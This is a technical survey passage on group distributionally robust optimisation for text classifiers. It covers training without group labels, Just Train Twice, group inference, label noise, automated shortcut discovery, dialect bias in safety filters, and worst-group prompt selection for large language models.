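A developer who knows of several shortcuts can in principle make a group for every combination of the label and all the attributes, but the number of groups grows very quickly. Treating the nine MultiNLI features from *UNMASK* as yes-or-no attributes and combining them with the three labels would make 1,536 groups, with an average of only 134 training examples each. Pairing each attribute separately with the label instead gives 54 overlapping groups, most of them much larger, but a classifier could still fail on combinations of attributes.

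Neither approach helps with a shortcut that the developer does not know about, or with an identity that has no group of its own. In the WILDS experiments that grouped comments by label and mentions of Black people, GroupDRO could not detect the fall in accuracy on harmless comments about LGBTQ people, because those comments were a small part of much larger groups and barely affected those groups' average losses.

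## What can be done when examples carry no group labels?

GroupDRO normally needs group labels in training, to compute the group losses, and in validation, to choose the hyperparameters and stopping point by worst-group accuracy. Many methods need no group labels for training, but most of them still need some for validation.

### Validation labels can matter more than training labels

Idrissi and colleagues used the validation data to choose each method's settings and stopping point, once by worst-group accuracy and once by average accuracy. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracy in per cent, averaged over MultiNLI, CivilComments and two image datasets.

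| Method | Group labels in training? | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Sampling classes equally | no | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Sampling groups equally | yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Subsampling groups | yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| GroupDRO | yes | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

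GroupDRO scored 65.6% without group labels on the validation set, compared with 73.5% for ERM with them. On these averages, a developer who can label either the training set or the validation set, but not both, would do better to label the validation set, which is also usually much smaller.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) offers a reason for the loss. Choosing models by average accuracy tends to favour weaker weight penalties and more training epochs, and upweighting rare examples stops having an effect under these conditions.

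The loss is probably smaller for text than these averages suggest. Idrissi and colleagues trained some image models for 360 epochs but BERT for only seven, so there were fewer chances to stop at a bad epoch on text. A developer can also choose a model by its accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels and lost only about three points on CivilComments in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

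Even so, many claims to need no group labels are weaker than they sound. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, aimed to avoid any additional information but used validation group labels to decide when to stop training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, describe a more recent method as free of training-group labels, but it fits its final layer on group-labelled validation data and uses the same labels to choose between networks. Labelling the validation data in both cases requires someone to already know what the shortcut is.

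A small set of group labels may be enough. On the bird photographs, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues cut the validation set to 119 examples without lowering worst-group accuracy, but accuracy fell by about 11 points when they halved the set again. This result may not hold for MultiNLI, where 119 randomly chosen examples would probably include only one entailment with a negation word.

### Training twice

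Just Train Twice (JTT) uses one model's mistakes to decide which examples the next model should concentrate on:

1. Train a model with ERM for a few epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new model on all the data, with each example in the error set repeated λ times.

In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, a first model that had learned the shortcut rule would misclassify exactly the 100 comments that break the pattern. Setting λ = 9 would give those comments the same total weight as the 900 that fit the pattern, so identity terms would no longer predict the label.

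Real error sets are much less tidy. The table compares the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, from the original results with that from Idrissi and colleagues.

| Method | MultiNLI, original | MultiNLI, Idrissi | CivilComments, original | CivilComments, Idrissi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.9 | 67.6 | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| JTT | 72.6 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| Sampling classes equally | – | 68.0 | – | 67.5 |
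| GroupDRO | 77.7 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 69.9 |

In the original experiments, JTT closed about half the gap between ERM and GroupDRO on MultiNLI and nearly all of it on CivilComments, but Idrissi and colleagues found no gain on MultiNLI. JTT has six settings to tune and ERM has four, but both got the same number of trials, so the search may have missed good values for JTT. JTT also took almost twice as long per epoch as ERM.

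The contents of the error set help explain why the gain on MultiNLI is limited. Figures reported by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues imply that the set contains roughly 30% of the training data and that only 3% of the set comes from the two minority groups. The rest are mostly sentence pairs that the first model found hard for other reasons. The set does include disproportionately few contradictions with a negation word, so JTT weakens the correlation between negation words and contradiction but does not remove it. Repeating the set five times would lower the share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation word from 76% to about 56%, compared with about 35% among other hypotheses.

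On CivilComments, JTT's error set contains about 11% of the training comments, which is also the share of comments that are toxic. This would happen if the first model, stopped early, classified almost every comment as non-toxic. JTT would then just be giving toxic comments more weight. Consistent with this explanation, sampling the classes equally does about as well as JTT.

JTT also needs a first model that still makes mistakes. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) points out that such methods fail when the model fits nearly all its training data, and that they cannot be applied to a finished model whose earlier checkpoints are gone. *UNMASK* left JTT out of its CivilComments comparison because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the training comments.

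### A second model that looks for hard distributions

Another approach applies DRO without groups, for example by minimising the average loss on whichever fraction α of the training examples currently has the highest loss. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues measured this method's worst-group accuracy at 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments, little better than ERM. They suspect this is partly because the set of high-loss examples keeps changing. On the bird photographs, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.6% to 77.1% when they updated its error set every ten epochs instead of every 50.

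Parametric DRO, which Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, develops, replaces the list of high-loss examples with a second neural network. This network is a generative model q_ψ, which assigns a probability to each possible example, and the two networks train against each other:

minimise over θ: max over ψ of E_{q_ψ}[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Training updates the second network's parameters ψ to give more probability to examples on which the classifier has a high loss, and updates the classifier's parameters θ to reduce that loss. A later version learns a weight for each training example instead of a full model of the text and rescales the weights within each batch.

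A network tends to give similar texts similar weights, which is an advantage over weighting each example freely. It cannot easily raise the weight of one mislabelled comment without also raising the weights of comments like it, so the weights are partly tied together, as they are in GroupDRO. But nothing directs the network towards shortcuts, so it will probably concentrate on long or sarcastic comments if those have the highest losses.

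Michel's experiments include toxicity detection on DWMW17 and FDCL18, with groups defined by language variety and label. The thesis reports that parametric DRO produced more robust models than other DRO methods, and that the later version did so reliably with little tuning. These comparisons support using a network to choose the distribution, but they don't establish that it can replace known groups, which would require comparing it with GroupDRO trained on the true groups.

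### Guessing the groups

Group inference guesses a group label for each training example and then runs GroupDRO or another method that needs groups. The simplest way to guess the labels is to learn from a few real ones. For example, Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), as *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes it, trains a model on a small set of group-labelled examples to predict groups, and then uses GroupDRO.

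Han and Zou's method, GIC, tries to find the spurious attribute without such examples. It relies on the fact that a spurious correlation usually varies between datasets, while the relation between a core feature and the label does not. The method needs a comparison dataset whose mix of groups differs from that of the training data, and it trains a classifier that assigns each text a guessed attribute a_w by solving

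minimise over w: H(y, a_w) − γ KL(P_train(y | a_w) ‖ P_comp(y | a_w))

The first term is the log loss from using the guessed attribute to predict the label, so it favours attributes that predict the label well. The second term measures how much the relation between attribute and label differs between the two datasets, and γ sets its weight.

Suppose identity terms predict the label correctly for 90% of the training comments and 70% of the comparison comments, while content is right for 85% of both. The first term, the log loss, is 0.33 for identity terms and 0.42 for content, and the KL difference is 0.12 for identity terms and zero for content. GIC selects identity terms because they have both the lower loss and the larger KL difference. If content were right 95% of the time, its log loss would be 0.20, and GIC would select identity terms only if γ exceeded about 1.1. If the two datasets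 had the same mix of groups, the second term would be zero and GIC would just learn to predict the label.

On CivilComments, using inferred groups instead of the true ones appears to lower worst-group accuracy only a little. Han and Zou list 70.0% for GroupDRO with the true groups and 69.9% for SSA. EIIL, which infers groups from an ERM model, reached 67.0%. GIC reached 72.5% when they combined it with LISA's method of blending pairs of examples, compared with 72.6% for LISA on the true groups.

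These results are weak evidence of how well the methods guess identities, because the inferred groups include the true label. Even if the guessed attribute were random, balancing the groups would still balance the classes, and class balancing accounted for most of the gain in the WILDS experiments. MultiNLI would be a better test because its classes are already balanced, but Han and Zou tested on CivilComments and three image datasets.

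Wrong guesses about groups lowered GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy more on the image datasets. On the bird photographs, it was 80.2% with GIC's groups and 89.9% with the true groups. On the celebrity photographs, it was 82.1% with GIC's groups and 87.2% with the true groups.

Inferred groups can also replace group labels on the validation data. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) treats groups as unknown in both the training and validation sets, infers them by clustering, and chooses GroupDRO's hyperparameters by accuracy on the inferred groups. This removes the hidden dependence on validation group labels, but if the clustering misses a shortcut, the validation score won't reveal it either.

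### What wrong group labels cost

Wrong attribute labels can fill a rare group with misplaced examples, much as wrong toxicity labels can fill a rare class. The example of 1,000 comments has 50 harmless comments with an identity term and 450 without one. If 10% of the attribute labels are wrong, 45 of the 50 stay in the right group, but 45 of the 450 are added to it, so half the group is mislabelled. The same happens to the rare group of toxic comments. When the four groups are then balanced, only 26% of the examples break the shortcut, compared with 50% if the labels were correct.

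*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a simplified linear model with unlimited data. In that model, subsampling and reweighting have the same worst-group accuracy, which falls steadily as the attribute labels become noisier. When half of the labels are wrong, neither method does better than ERM.

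They also retrained the last layer of existing networks after flipping attribute labels at random. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply with only 5% or 10% of the labels wrong, whereas noise had little effect on CivilComments. The group counts explain the difference:

| Group | Correct members with 5% errors | Correct members with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, entailment with negation | 30% | 17% |
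| CivilComments, non-toxic with identity mention | 92% | 85% |

Negation words are so rare that, if 10% of the group labels were wrong, most of the hypotheses labelled as having a negation word would not contain one. Stromberg and colleagues did not test GroupDRO, but it should have the same problem. A classifier could fail on every entailment that does contain a negation word and still get most of the labelled group right, so GroupDRO might not treat that group as the worst.

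One proposed alternative, RAD, first fits a linear classifier to the network's features with a strong L1 penalty, so that it uses only a few of them. This is meant to make the classifier rely on the shortcut and misclassify examples where the shortcut fails. RAD then trains a second linear classifier that gives the misclassified examples more weight. On MultiNLI, RAD matched the group-based methods at 5% noise and beat them at 10%.

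The paper's journal version has a stronger title, *For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations*, which goes too far as general advice. RAD needs clean group labels on a held-out set to choose its penalties and weights, and these choices strongly affect its results. Replacing the L1 penalty in the first step with one on squared weights lowered worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 81.6% to 51.2%. The case for ignoring annotations also depends on the annotations being noisy, and the negation labels in MultiNLI are not. The advice makes more sense for attributes that people or models have to judge, such as dialect.

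Automatic labelling has trouble with rare groups on images as well. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested GroupDRO and several other correction methods with both true group labels and labels from SpRAy. SpRAy makes a heatmap of the pixels that influenced each prediction and clusters the heatmaps to find different ways the model reaches its decisions. It worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority groups were very small. The study applied GroupDRO to networks that were already biased instead of using it from the start of training, so its results apply mainly to repairing a finished model.

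### Searching text for shortcuts

Text has an advantage over images here, because a short program can describe many shortcuts exactly. *UNMASK* uses a language model to write such programs, each of which returns true or false for any text. The pipeline has four main steps:

1. **Propose patterns.** The language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word", with a line of code for each.
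2. **Test for a correlation.** After repairing faulty code and merging duplicates, the pipeline checks whether each pattern predicts a label more often than chance would allow. The result must hold again on a separate part of the data.
3. **Test for reliance.** A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the pipeline concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.
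4. **Form groups.** Each remaining pattern, combined with the label, defines a set of groups.

For MultiNLI, the language model proposed 625 patterns. After repairs and merging, 172 remained, and the pipeline kept the ten that scored best on the statistical tests. These include the known shortcuts of word overlap for entailment, negation for contradiction and long hypotheses for neutral. Removing word overlap lowered BERT's probability for entailment by about 15 points, and removing negation lowered its probability for contradiction by about 8.

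Unlike the standard four-word list, the negation pattern includes "not" and contractions such as "didn't". It covers 31.6% of contradictions, compared with 16% for the list. But it leaves out "nobody", and the code splits sentences only at spaces, so it would miss "nothing" before a full stop.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the strongest correlation pairs "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, and neither model met the test's criterion for relying on it. *UNMASK* treats this as evidence that a strong correlation need not lead to reliance. However, the average shift was 7.4 points, almost as large as for negation, and the pattern covers only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect the effect.

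On CivilComments, six of the ten patterns contained identity words. Together, they recovered all of the dataset's eight identities except "male" and "female", without any identity labels. Three other patterns were new: interjections, frequent use of "you", and derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing the derogatory words had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points.

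That result shows a problem with using the patterns automatically. Insults often make a comment toxic, so a classifier should take them into account. The edits show that BERT underrates toxic comments without obvious insults, but they cannot show whether the data should be balanced to remove the link between insults and toxicity. Somebody still has to decide which patterns are spurious. The size of each effect is also uncertain, because the pipeline often removes several patterns in one edit.

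For last-layer retraining on CivilComments, the discovered groups work about as well as hand-labelled ones, for which the published worst-group accuracy is 70.1%. Groups from simpler searches did worse with the same retraining method:

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No groups (ERM) | 59.0% |
| Ten words most associated with a label | 64.8% |
| Language model's suggestions without statistical tests | 65.1% |
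| Word associations with statistical tests | 68.2% |
| Full *UNMASK* pipeline | 71.8% |

The ten words in the second row were all insults, and none was an identity term. Groups based on them still raised accuracy by almost six points on average, with wide variation between runs. Part of the gain in every row therefore probably comes from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments. The full pipeline's advantage also depends on the correction method. With product of experts, which trains the main classifier alongside a model that sees only the shortcuts, the word associations gave 69.3% and *UNMASK* gave 66.0%. *UNMASK*'s groups made that classifier more accurate on non-toxic comments about all eight identities, but less accurate on toxic ones.

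None of these results come from GroupDRO itself. The closest test used SCER, which builds on GroupDRO. SCER reached 67.1% on CivilComments with a single attribute that records whether any of the ten patterns is present.

Programs of this kind cannot capture topic, style or meaning. A language model could label such attributes by reading each comment and judging, for example, whether it mentions a religion. *UNMASK* used programs rather than language-model judgements to assign patterns to examples, but it also checked how well a language model judges labels. Its evaluator agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 inference examples selected for being contentious, and in an audit of 100 edits that the evaluator had accepted, 94 kept the correct label. An error rate of 6% would be tolerable for identity mentions in CivilComments, but in a group as rare as MultiNLI's entailments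 with negation, it would mean that most of the examples assigned to the group did not belong there.

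## Does GroupDRO help classifiers built on large language models?

There is too little evidence to tell. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model with billions of parameters using GroupDRO on MultiNLI or CivilComments with the standard groups. We can't infer the answer from the BERT results, because a larger model may start with better features, rely on different shortcuts, or memorise rare examples more easily. The most direct comparison comes from a medical task, and the most careful recent study applies the worst-group criterion to prompts instead of training.

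### Where the objective can enter

The simplest way to classify text with a large language model is to prompt it, for example by asking whether a comment is toxic. Prompting doesn't update the model's parameters, so there is no training loss for GroupDRO to minimise.

When a model is fine-tuned to write the label as text, the loss on an example is the negative log-probability of the label's tokens, and GroupDRO can average this over each group as usual. Longer outputs make the group losses harder to interpret. A structured answer may contain brackets, quotations and several labels, so a group's loss depends partly on tokens that have little to do with the classification.

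A developer can also freeze the language model and train a small classifier on its features, as in last-layer retraining. With a linear classifier and the log loss, the objective is convex, so some set of fixed group weights would give the same solution as GroupDRO. The classifier can still memorise a small training set. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, produces 4,096 features at each position in a text, enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any two-class labelling of about 4,000 examples. Training on a small group-balanced set would therefore still need regularisation.

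With prompts, the worst-group criterion can guide the choice between candidates:

maximise over prompts S: min over g of A_g(S)

Here A_g(S) is the model's accuracy on group g with prompt S. This objective has the same form as GroupDRO's, but the search compares finished prompts instead of following a gradient, and it needs no group weights.

### Gaps between groups in prompted models

Large language models still do much better on some groups than on others. *Something Just Like TRuST*, a 2025 study of toxicity detection, found accuracies from 41% to 100% depending on which social group a text targeted, and reasoning before answering helped very little. The study took 40% of its test texts from another language model, GPT-3.

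*ModelCitizens* (2025) also found that accuracy varied by group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were most accurate on texts about Muslims, while most models did badly on texts about Jewish and Latino people. All the models became less accurate when the task included the surrounding conversation. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the sizes of these gaps may be out of date.

As with trained classifiers, such a gap does not prove that a model relies on a spurious correlation. Prompting doesn't fit the model to the CivilComments training set, so the correlations there need not affect its answers. The gap could also come from pretraining or the wording of the prompt.

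A small gap can be equally misleading. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reanalysed the answers of 56 older language models to 2,000 CivilComments prompts, half mentioning Black people and half mentioning White people. One model flagged comments as toxic at rates only 1.0 percentage point apart in the two halves, but its accuracy was 29.7%. Since 29.4% of the comments were toxic, it probably called almost everything toxic.

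Recent models also still have difficulty with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that these models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases when the question was negated. This shows that the models fail to process negation, but it doesn't show that they treat it as a sign of contradiction.

### Fine-tuning large models

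*STaR-DRO* compares GroupDRO with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The task was to assign codes such as "shared decision-making" to messages between patients and clinicians, and to quote the words that supported each code. The training set had only 1,268 sentences. Each model trained for three epochs using low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and the robust objectives applied only in the second and third epochs.

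Standard GroupDRO helped only the largest model. The paper's own method, also called STaR-DRO, averages each group's loss over time and gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult, without lowering the weight of easier groups below normal. Its average validation loss across groups was 21.3% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning and 14.8% lower than with standard GroupDRO. These figures imply that standard GroupDRO reduced the loss by roughly 8% from its level with ordinary fine-tuning, even though it made the smaller models' labels less accurate. One possible reason is that the loss covers quotations and formatting as well as labels.

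The groups came from the structure of the labels, such as the code or the number of annotations, so these results provide little evidence about shortcuts.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, studied shortcuts in larger models but compared GroupDRO only on BERT-Base. Their method, InterpoLL, blends the representation of an example that fits the shortcut with that of an example from the same class that doesn't. They fine-tuned T5-3B, which has three billion parameters, and tested it on HANS, where word overlap between two sentences is a poor guide to entailment. Accuracy was 78.9% with ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) and 84.5% with InterpoLL. Ordinary fine-tuning left room for improvement at that size, but the experiment doesn't show how much GroupDRO would have helped.

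Group Robust Preference Optimization applies a worst-group objective to pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) used it in *FinRegQA-EU* to train Llama 3.2 to answer questions about financial regulation, which is not a classification task.

### A small filter in front of a large model

Developers often protect a large generative model with a much smaller text classifier. *Not Safe for All* examines such filters for text-to-image systems. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to translate 2,216 toxic and 2,400 harmless prompts from Standard American English into African American, Chicano, Colloquial Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English.

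One existing filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in Standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Random typos that changed the text's representation by a similar amount barely changed these rates, so the filter was responding to features of the dialects, not just to unfamiliar text. However, it flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in Standard English.

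To test remedies, the researchers retrained DistilBERT, the network behind NSFW-T. They kept the training set size fixed and varied the share of Standard English. GroupDRO used 12 groups, one for each combination of the six language varieties and two toxicity labels. A third method kept the ordinary loss but sampled the 12 groups equally. The table gives averages over ten runs. The last column is the average difference in false-alarm rate between each dialect and Standard English, in percentage points.

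| Standard English in training | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | False-alarm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ERM | 95.0% | 68.2% | 11.5 |
| 99.5% | ERM | 97.7% | 84.6% | 5.2 |
| 99.5% | ERM with balanced sampling | 98.7% | 90.8% | 3.0 |
| 99.5% | GroupDRO | 98.7% | 91.5% | 2.9 |
| One-sixth | ERM | 100.0% | 99.95% | 0.0 |

When the data was 99.5% Standard English, GroupDRO nearly halved the false-alarm gap and raised average accuracy by a point. But balanced sampling alone accounts for 6.2 of the 6.9 points that GroupDRO gained on the worst group. The paper concludes that training on the dialects more often mattered more than the worst-group loss.

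Even the benefit of balanced sampling is uncertain. Worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points between runs, so the difference between ERM and GroupDRO has a standard error of about eight points if the runs are independent. Much of this variation is probably due to the scarcity of dialect text. The training set had roughly 4,150 prompts, so a 0.5% share of dialect text is about 21 prompts, or two for each of the ten dialect groups. With 1% dialect text, ERM's worst-group accuracy was already 99.5%.

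The task was also unusually easy. The toxic prompts came from a collection of risky image requests and the harmless ones from captions of everyday photographs, so a classifier could probably separate them by subject alone. The experiment varied the amount of dialect text given to the filter but did not vary how strongly dialect predicted toxicity.

Balanced data also did better than GroupDRO in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026). Tan, Sheng and colleagues trained text classifiers on three datasets in which the source of a text predicted its label, then reversed that correlation at test time. ERM and GroupDRO both averaged 57% worst-group accuracy, while upsampling and downsampling reached 64% and 65%.

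### RobustDebias uses a different kind of DRO

In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) present a method for reducing social stereotypes in "large language models", but they tested it on BERT and three related networks. They fine-tuned the networks to fill in masked words in template sentences about different kinds of people, so the experiments don't measure classification.

RobustDebias replaces GroupDRO's fixed groups with six groups formed by a second network, an autoencoder. This network compresses each sentence's representation and assigns the sentence to a group. Its training gives more weight to rarer demographics, such as religion or race, so it still requires information about which demographic each sentence concerns. The language model then trains on the k highest losses within groups. The paper describes this last step in two ways. The earlier algorithm that RobustDebias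 follows uses only the group with the highest such loss, but the description of RobustDebias averages the selected losses from every group.

Gandhi and colleagues include a baseline called "Group", but its formula weights each group's loss by the group's share of the batch, which makes it the same as ERM. Yet "Group" and ERM gave clearly different results on RoBERTa, so either the code differs from the formula or results vary a lot between runs. They fine-tuned each model only once.

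On one test of stereotypes, a score of 50% means that a model prefers stereotyped and anti-stereotyped completions equally often. BERT scored 59.2% with ERM, 59.8% with "Group" and 52.3% with RobustDebias. A version of RobustDebias whose autoencoder did not use demographic information scored 53.3%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on using demographic information, the feature that distinguishes RobustDebias from earlier work, and none of it is evidence about GroupDRO.

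### Choosing prompts by their worst group

Automatic prompt optimisation starts with a human-written prompt, uses a language model to propose alternatives, and keeps those that score best on labelled examples. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) asked how much of the resulting gain in worst-group accuracy is real.

The experiments tested prompts from several optimisers, along with eleven one-line edits of the original prompt that changed only how readily the model should answer "yes" when unsure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the optimisers' candidate prompts, and Gemma 3 12B classified the texts. The groups were eight identities in CivilComments, ten genres in MultiNLI, and six languages in a multilingual toxicity dataset. The MultiNLI task was to say whether the hypothesis contradicted the premise. Because the MultiNLI groups were genres and not combinations of label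 and negation, the results do not show whether prompts can reduce reliance on negation words.

The score for each group was balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes. Marchenko and Somov found that the usual worst-group accuracy on CivilComments mostly tracked how often Gemma answered "toxic", so a prompt could raise it while causing many more errors on the other class.

Testing many prompts makes the best one look better than it is. If ten prompts were all as good as the original, and their measured differences from it had independent errors with a standard error of 1.3 points, the best would still appear to gain two points on average. Real prompts make related errors on the same test examples, so the researchers estimated this chance gain by resampling the examples 4,000 times and scoring every prompt on each resample. The table gives accuracies in per cent and gains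 in percentage points.

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with the original | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Worst group with the original prompt | White, 66.5 | Verbatim, 83.8 | Amharic, 72.1 |
| Best gain in worst-group accuracy | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Best gain expected by chance | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Probability of so large a gain by chance | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
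| Best gain on the initially worst group | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

On CivilComments, the best gain was smaller than chance alone would produce. Of the 36 prompts, 31 significantly changed Gemma's accuracy on the worse of the two classes, but none significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test set, and five made it worse. The prompts mainly traded missed toxic comments for false alarms, much as GroupDRO seemed to do when Yang and colleagues trained BERT on this dataset.

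The gain on MultiNLI was larger than chance would explain. It was in Verbatim, a genre of popular writing about language, which remained the worst-performing genre with every optimised prompt.

In multilingual toxicity classification, the usual measure, worst-group accuracy, understated one prompt's improvement. The prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points, but worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 because German then became the worst. At nearly the same false-alarm rate, the prompt scored 5.1 points higher on Amharic than the best one-line edit, so the improvement did not come only from flagging more comments. Reporting the gain on the initially worst group alongside the gain in worst-group accuracy would reveal such cases.

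More groups also make real gains harder to detect, because each group contains fewer examples. On the full MultiNLI test set, 17 of the 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the original. When the researchers split the same examples at random into ten groups and used the lowest group score, none of the prompts were significantly better. On CivilComments, the group with the lowest score remained the lowest in fewer than half of the resamples.

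The study did not directly test whether optimising for the worst group works better than optimising for the average. The closest test was to reselect the winning prompt from finished searches using a different metric. This changed the winner in about half of the CivilComments and MultiNLI runs, but average accuracy on the worst quarter of the groups changed little. The searches on those datasets were also at a disadvantage because their small training sets, unlike the validation data, which covered every group, contained no examples from the group that was worst with the original prompt.

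### Gains that disappeared on other models

Four optimised prompts, two for MultiNLI and two for multilingual toxicity, significantly improved performance on the initially worst group. Marchenko and Somov ran these prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. Both models were about as accurate as Gemma with the original prompt and did poorly on largely the same groups.

None of the gains on Gemma carried over to GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. On GPT-4o-mini, all four prompts did worse than the original, and the losses on MultiNLI were significant. On Qwen3-235B, one MultiNLI prompt caused a significant loss, the other had almost no effect, and both toxicity prompts lowered accuracy on Amharic. The effects on the two new models were 3.8 to 9.8 points below the gains on Gemma.

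Luck in choosing the four prompts could explain gains that shrink towards zero, but not significant losses. More likely, the optimisers fitted the prompts to Gemma's errors. A developer who changes models therefore needs to retest the prompt on each group, which cost the researchers less than $2.50 per benchmark.
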